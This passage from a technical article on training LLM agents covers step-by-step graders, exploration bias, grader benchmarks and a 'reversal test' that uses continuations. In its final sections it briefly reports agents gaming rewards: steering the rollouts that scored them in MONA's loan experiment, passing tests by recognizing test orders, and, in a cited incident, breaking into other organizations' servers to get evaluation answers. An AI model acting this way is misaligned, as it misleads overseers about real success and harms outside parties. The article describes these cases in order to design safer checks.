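Jev made the same mistake when it judged a step from only the log up to that point. In one run, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, opened a microwave and heated the mug. Jev scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. When it saw the whole run, it changed the scores to 0.60 and 0.76. Like the failing test in the tax bug, opening the microwave is a step whose use becomes clear only later. The 0.60 is still generous for a step that the agent had to undo.

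The wording of the question mattered too. One version asked whether the task would succeed after the action, and another asked whether the action had made a useful contribution. When the grader could see the whole run, the first question hardly separated the steps, because every step in a run shared the same outcome. Steps that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than steps that changed nothing, compared with 0.36 higher under the second question.

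Liu and colleagues then trained agents on each combination of question and view.

| What Jev saw | What Jev was asked | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (outcome reward only) | Nothing | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| The run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| The run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| The whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
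| The whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Answering the question about success means estimating an action value. That question worked about as well as the other one when Jev had to predict the result, but less well when Jev could read the result from the log. The figures for outcome rewards alone come from another team's paper, so the comparisons among the other four rows are more reliable. No run was longer than 30 actions.

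These agents had little opportunity to manipulate the hindsight scores because Jev received only their actions and the environment's responses, not their reasoning. An agent that writes reports or emails would have more opportunity to do so.

### Too little credit for exploring, or too much

*Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) argues that existing training methods undervalue actions that gather useful information but don't directly advance the task. It gives two reasons why this can happen even with an unbiased grader.

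Agents often can't return to where they were. For example, an agent might open a menu to see what it contains and be unable to find its way back. If the run fails, training penalizes opening the menu, even if what the agent saw there was useful.

The second reason comes from comparing actions taken in the same situation. Suppose the agent opens the menu, returns to the original screen and then taps the right button, which earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tap is worth 1 and opening the menu, two steps earlier, is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Both actions started from the same screen, so a method that compares them gives opening the menu below-average credit, even though the agent may have needed to open it to find the button.

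Hua and colleagues taught their agents to undo a step, and compared actions only if the agent had visited the screen equally often before taking them. They also added a reward for exploring, which is the larger of two estimates:

usefulness of what the agent already knows, or
γ² × usefulness of that knowledge plus what the action revealed.

A separately trained model supplies the estimates. In an invented example, the agent's knowledge is worth 0.3 now and would be worth 0.8 after it looked at the menu. The second estimate is 0.81 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65, which is higher than 0.3, so exploring earns extra credit. If the agent's knowledge were already worth 0.7, exploring would earn no extra credit.

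On AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, their largest agent succeeded 82.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best of four other training methods. On ALFWorld the figures were 76.0% and 61.3%. Without the separate comparison groups, both exploration and success rose at first and then collapsed, which supports the second explanation. Simply telling agents to explore lowered success in 8 of 12 combinations of training method and model size.

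Fan and colleagues found the opposite bias on WebShop. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so Jev scored purchases low and searches high. With one average for all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. As in the take-or-invest game, the low scores may have been accurate for the current agent but still discouraged the only step that could complete the task.

The researchers could detect this before training by comparing Jev's average score for each kind of action. To correct it, they subtracted from each score the average for that kind of action instead of the overall average. Suppose purchases average 0.2 and all steps average 0.5. A fairly good purchase that scores 0.4 then gets a credit of 0.2 instead of −0.1. But the credits for purchases now add up to zero, as do those for searches, so the step scores no longer influence whether the agent searches or buys.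 The agent has to learn that from the outcome reward, which a purely myopic learner doesn't have.

This bias isn't inevitable. Liu and colleagues used a single average on WebShop and still reached 71.4%. They asked a different question and weighted the scores differently.

### Rewarding exploration directly

A designer might try to correct a bias against exploration by scoring exploration separately. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, tested this on agents that write research proposals. An agent has up to five steps in which to search for papers, simulate a debate between experts, challenge an assumption or write. The full version of the agent also chooses how adventurous to be, from level 1 to level 5, with each level described in words. For example, a level 1 search looks up the proposal's own terms, while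 a level 5 search looks in distant fields.

One training method rewarded only the final proposal. Another based half of the reward on step scores, which measured whether each step opened a new direction and how much it contributed to the final proposal. The table shows how often the agents' proposals beat reference proposals based on funded projects.

| Agent | Reward | Wins on predicted citations | Wins on originality |
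|---|---|---|---|
| No adventurousness levels | None (untrained) | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| No adventurousness levels | Final proposal | 24.9% | 46.6% |
| No adventurousness levels | Final proposal and steps | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| With levels | Final proposal | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| With levels | Final proposal and steps | 26.2% | 61.6% |

Step scores made the full agent's proposals more original but lowered their predicted citations and narrowed the range of research approaches. For the simpler agent, they removed nearly all the benefit of training. Kargupta and colleagues concluded that rewarding only the final proposal gave the best balance. The models that judged the proposals agreed with human annotators on only about three quarters of the comparisons, so small differences may not be reliable, but the simpler agent's loss is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

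### How graders compare with experts

If step scores can do this much good or harm, a designer needs to know how accurate they are. Several benchmarks measure this by comparing models' scores with experts' labels.

NVIDIA's *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest, with 67,264 labels on agents' steps in 305 computer tasks. The labels record which subgoal a step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The table shows agreement scores out of 100 for the best grader (a version of GPT-5.6) and for a second human expert.

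| Question about the step | Best grader | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The grader was good at recognizing finished work but much worse at recognizing progress toward it, which is what a score for an intermediate step has to measure. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging progress is more subjective. For example, a menu option can seem missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and a code change can add a feature while introducing a bug.

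In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps as +1 for effective, 0 for neutral or exploratory and −1 for harmful. The best of 20 graders agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps, but located the first error in only 65.8% of runs. Neutral and exploratory steps were the hardest to judge. The two graders examined in detail mostly mistook them for effective ones, so graders on this benchmark tend to rate such steps too highly.

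That result doesn't establish how graders treat useful exploration, because the neutral category also includes redundant remarks, and a step that clearly reduces uncertainty can earn +1. The labels themselves could also bias an agent against exploration. The researchers added the 0 label to avoid penalizing necessary exploration, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring step would still choose a routine +1 over an exploratory 0.

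These imperfect scores can still be useful. Each of five graders was better at choosing among eight attempts at a research question when its step labels were used along with its verdict on the outcome. With the best grader, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. Graders also do better when they are asked simpler questions. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a model that sorted 1,250 steps into useful and not useful agreed with experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other.

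*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on pairs of actions instead of single steps. At each of 984 decision points, a grader had to choose between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and many openly available models, including process reward models built for mathematics, struggled to exceed 55%. Graders trained specifically on tool use did much better.

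For most of these pairs, the correct action came from a reference solution or from a model that had seen one. A benchmark built this way can't show that an unconventional action would have worked better. Experts may also share the grader's bias toward visible progress. To check for this bias, a designer has to find out what the actions lead to.

### The reversal test

A designer can test a step-by-step grader by looking for *reversals*, cases where the grader scores one action higher than another but the agent does better after taking the lower-scored action.

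1. Pick decision points at random from the agent's runs and save the complete state at each.
2. Collect two plausible actions at each point and note the type of choice, such as whether to gather information or act directly.
3. Have the grader score both actions, with the same information it would have in training, and record which one it prefers.
4. Run many continuations from each action and compare how often they succeed.
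5. Count the reversals for each type of choice.

The main parts of this test already exist. *ASCT* (2026) runs alternative actions from the same recoverable state through to final outcomes, though it uses the results to train the agent. Restoring a state exactly takes some care. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 1,024 continuations from 64 saved states and checked that the observations, available actions, model input and environment all matched. The test isn't possible where an action has lasting effects outside the system, such as sending a real email, unless the designer can simulate those effects.

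A test of a step-by-step grader should choose decision points at random. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves computation by having a judge pick the part of a run that seems decisive. In a grader test, such a judge might miss the same actions that the grader undervalues.

The second action may have to come from another model or a person, because in 47 of those 64 saved states the agent chose the same action all eight times it was asked. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) has a useful definition for sorting choices by type. It defines an exploratory action as a reasonable and informative probe that isn't part of the core path to success. A failed first attempt can count if it is informative, but repeating it without learning anything doesn't. The designer should assign types before seeing the continuations. Otherwise, actions that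 happened to lead to success are more likely to be labeled exploratory.

If the grader scores in hindsight, it needs a complete run for each action. Step 4 should then use new continuations, so that one lucky run can't influence both the score and the check.

### Telling bias from noise

Suppose a designer tests 100 pairs and gets these invented results.

| Type of choice | Pairs | Reversals | Share |
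|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Gather information or act directly | 40 | 14 | 35% |

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the grader is probably less reliable on choices about gathering information. But this doesn't show a bias against gathering information, because those choices may be harder to judge. To test for bias, the designer also has to check which action the grader wrongly rated higher. Suppose gathering information worked better in 20 of the 40 pairs and acting directly worked better in the other 20.

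| What worked better | Pairs | Reversals, biased grader | Reversals, noisy grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Acting directly | 20 | 2 | 7 |

Each grader makes 14 mistakes. The biased one undervalues information in 12 cases and overvalues it in two. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The noisy grader's mistakes are split evenly between the two directions, so they slow learning but tend to cancel out over many steps. The biased grader's mistakes keep pushing the agent away from gathering information.

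The designer should compare the share of each kind of pair that the grader gets wrong, not the raw counts. If gathering information worked better in 30 of the 40 pairs, an unbiased grader that was wrong 35% of the time in both directions would undervalue information about ten times and overvalue it only three or four times. Reversals can also favor gathering information, as they might have with Jev's preference for searching on WebShop.

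Averaging several scores reduces noise but does not remove bias. To reduce bias, the designer can reword the question, show the grader more of the run, or compare each action only with others of its kind, and then repeat the test. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is worthwhile. The question and view of the run that best separated useful steps from useless ones in recorded runs also trained the best agent, and checking them on recorded runs required far fewer resources than training.

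### How many continuations the test needs

Continuations are noisy too. If an action leads to success about half the time, the success rate measured over 20 continuations has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11.

The difference between two success rates, each estimated from 20 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.16. Suppose one action really succeeds 55% of the time and the other 45%. The worse action will have the higher measured rate about a fifth of the time, and the two will tie in another tenth of cases. So in some apparent reversals, the grader was right and the continuations were misleading.

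A single reversal is therefore weak evidence, so the designer has to pool the results. Over the 40 pairs about gathering information, the error that the continuations add to the average difference falls to 0.16/√40 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The whole test takes 100 × 2 × 20 = 4,000 continuations. A smaller experiment can easily be inconclusive. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* used 1,024 continuations to test whether the choice of action mattered more in some states than in others, and the result was compatible with no difference.

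Running the continuations in two separate batches shows how much of this is luck. If the batches often disagree about which action is better, many of the reversals are probably false. Where the environment allows it, the designer can also use the same random events in both branches, so that a lucky search result helps both actions equally. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) couples its branches this way.

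The test works better for exploration and short-term sacrifices than for hedging and randomization. If skipping a database backup causes a disaster in 1% of cases, 20 continuations have an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the backup will look like a wasted minute. The designer would have to cause some failures on purpose and weight them by how often they occur naturally. Continuations from a single random audit also can't show how well the audit policy deters fraud.

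### Repeating the test with a stronger agent

The results also depend on which agent continues the run. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn only from final outcomes. Some questioned a simulated patient and then chose an answer to a medical question. The agents became more successful during training but didn't learn to ask more informative questions.

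To find out why, the researchers kept an agent's questions and the answers it received, but had a stronger model or a set of rules interpret them. Informative questions were then much more closely linked to success. The original agent used the answers so poorly that asking a good question helped it little. Training made it rely on the answers even less. Replacing every answer with "Unknown" lowered its success rate from 41.3% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61.0% to 55.5% afterward.

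If a reversal test uses this agent's own continuations, asking questions will show little benefit, so a grader that penalizes questions will pass. The designer should therefore repeat the test with a stronger agent continuing from the same states. If the grader undervalues information with both agents, it is biased even for the weaker one. If the reversals appear only with the stronger agent, the grader's scores suit the current agent but could keep it stuck in its current strategy, as in the take-or-invest game.

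In that case, the agent first has to learn to use what it finds. Zou and colleagues shifted credit toward questions that brought new evidence and steps where the agent used evidence well, which raised performance by up to 60 percentage points. As with Setlur and colleagues' helper models, the stronger agent shouldn't be so strong that it succeeds regardless of the first action.

### Why rollouts are safer as a check than as a reward

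When *MONA*'s loan experiment took its approval scores from rollouts, the agent learned to steer the rollouts. In a reversal test, the continuations don't affect the agent's training, so it gains nothing by influencing them. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) similarly separates testing from training for robots. A teacher demonstrates how to recover from a mistake, and the student robot then tries to continue from there. If it fails, the teacher demonstrates more, but the student's own attempts never become examples to imitate.

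A flawed measure of success can still mislead the designer. If an agent passes the web shop's tests by recognizing the test orders, an action that leads it to do so will look better than an honest repair, and a grader that scores the honest repair higher will seem wrong. Wang and colleagues mention a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organizations' servers to get the answers to an evaluation. Continuations therefore need a secure, isolated environment, and someone should read a sample of the reversals before changing the grader.

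It would be risky to skip that reading and automatically retrain the grader to agree with the continuations. The rollouts would then become a training signal again, and the agent could learn the first steps of a hack from the grader.
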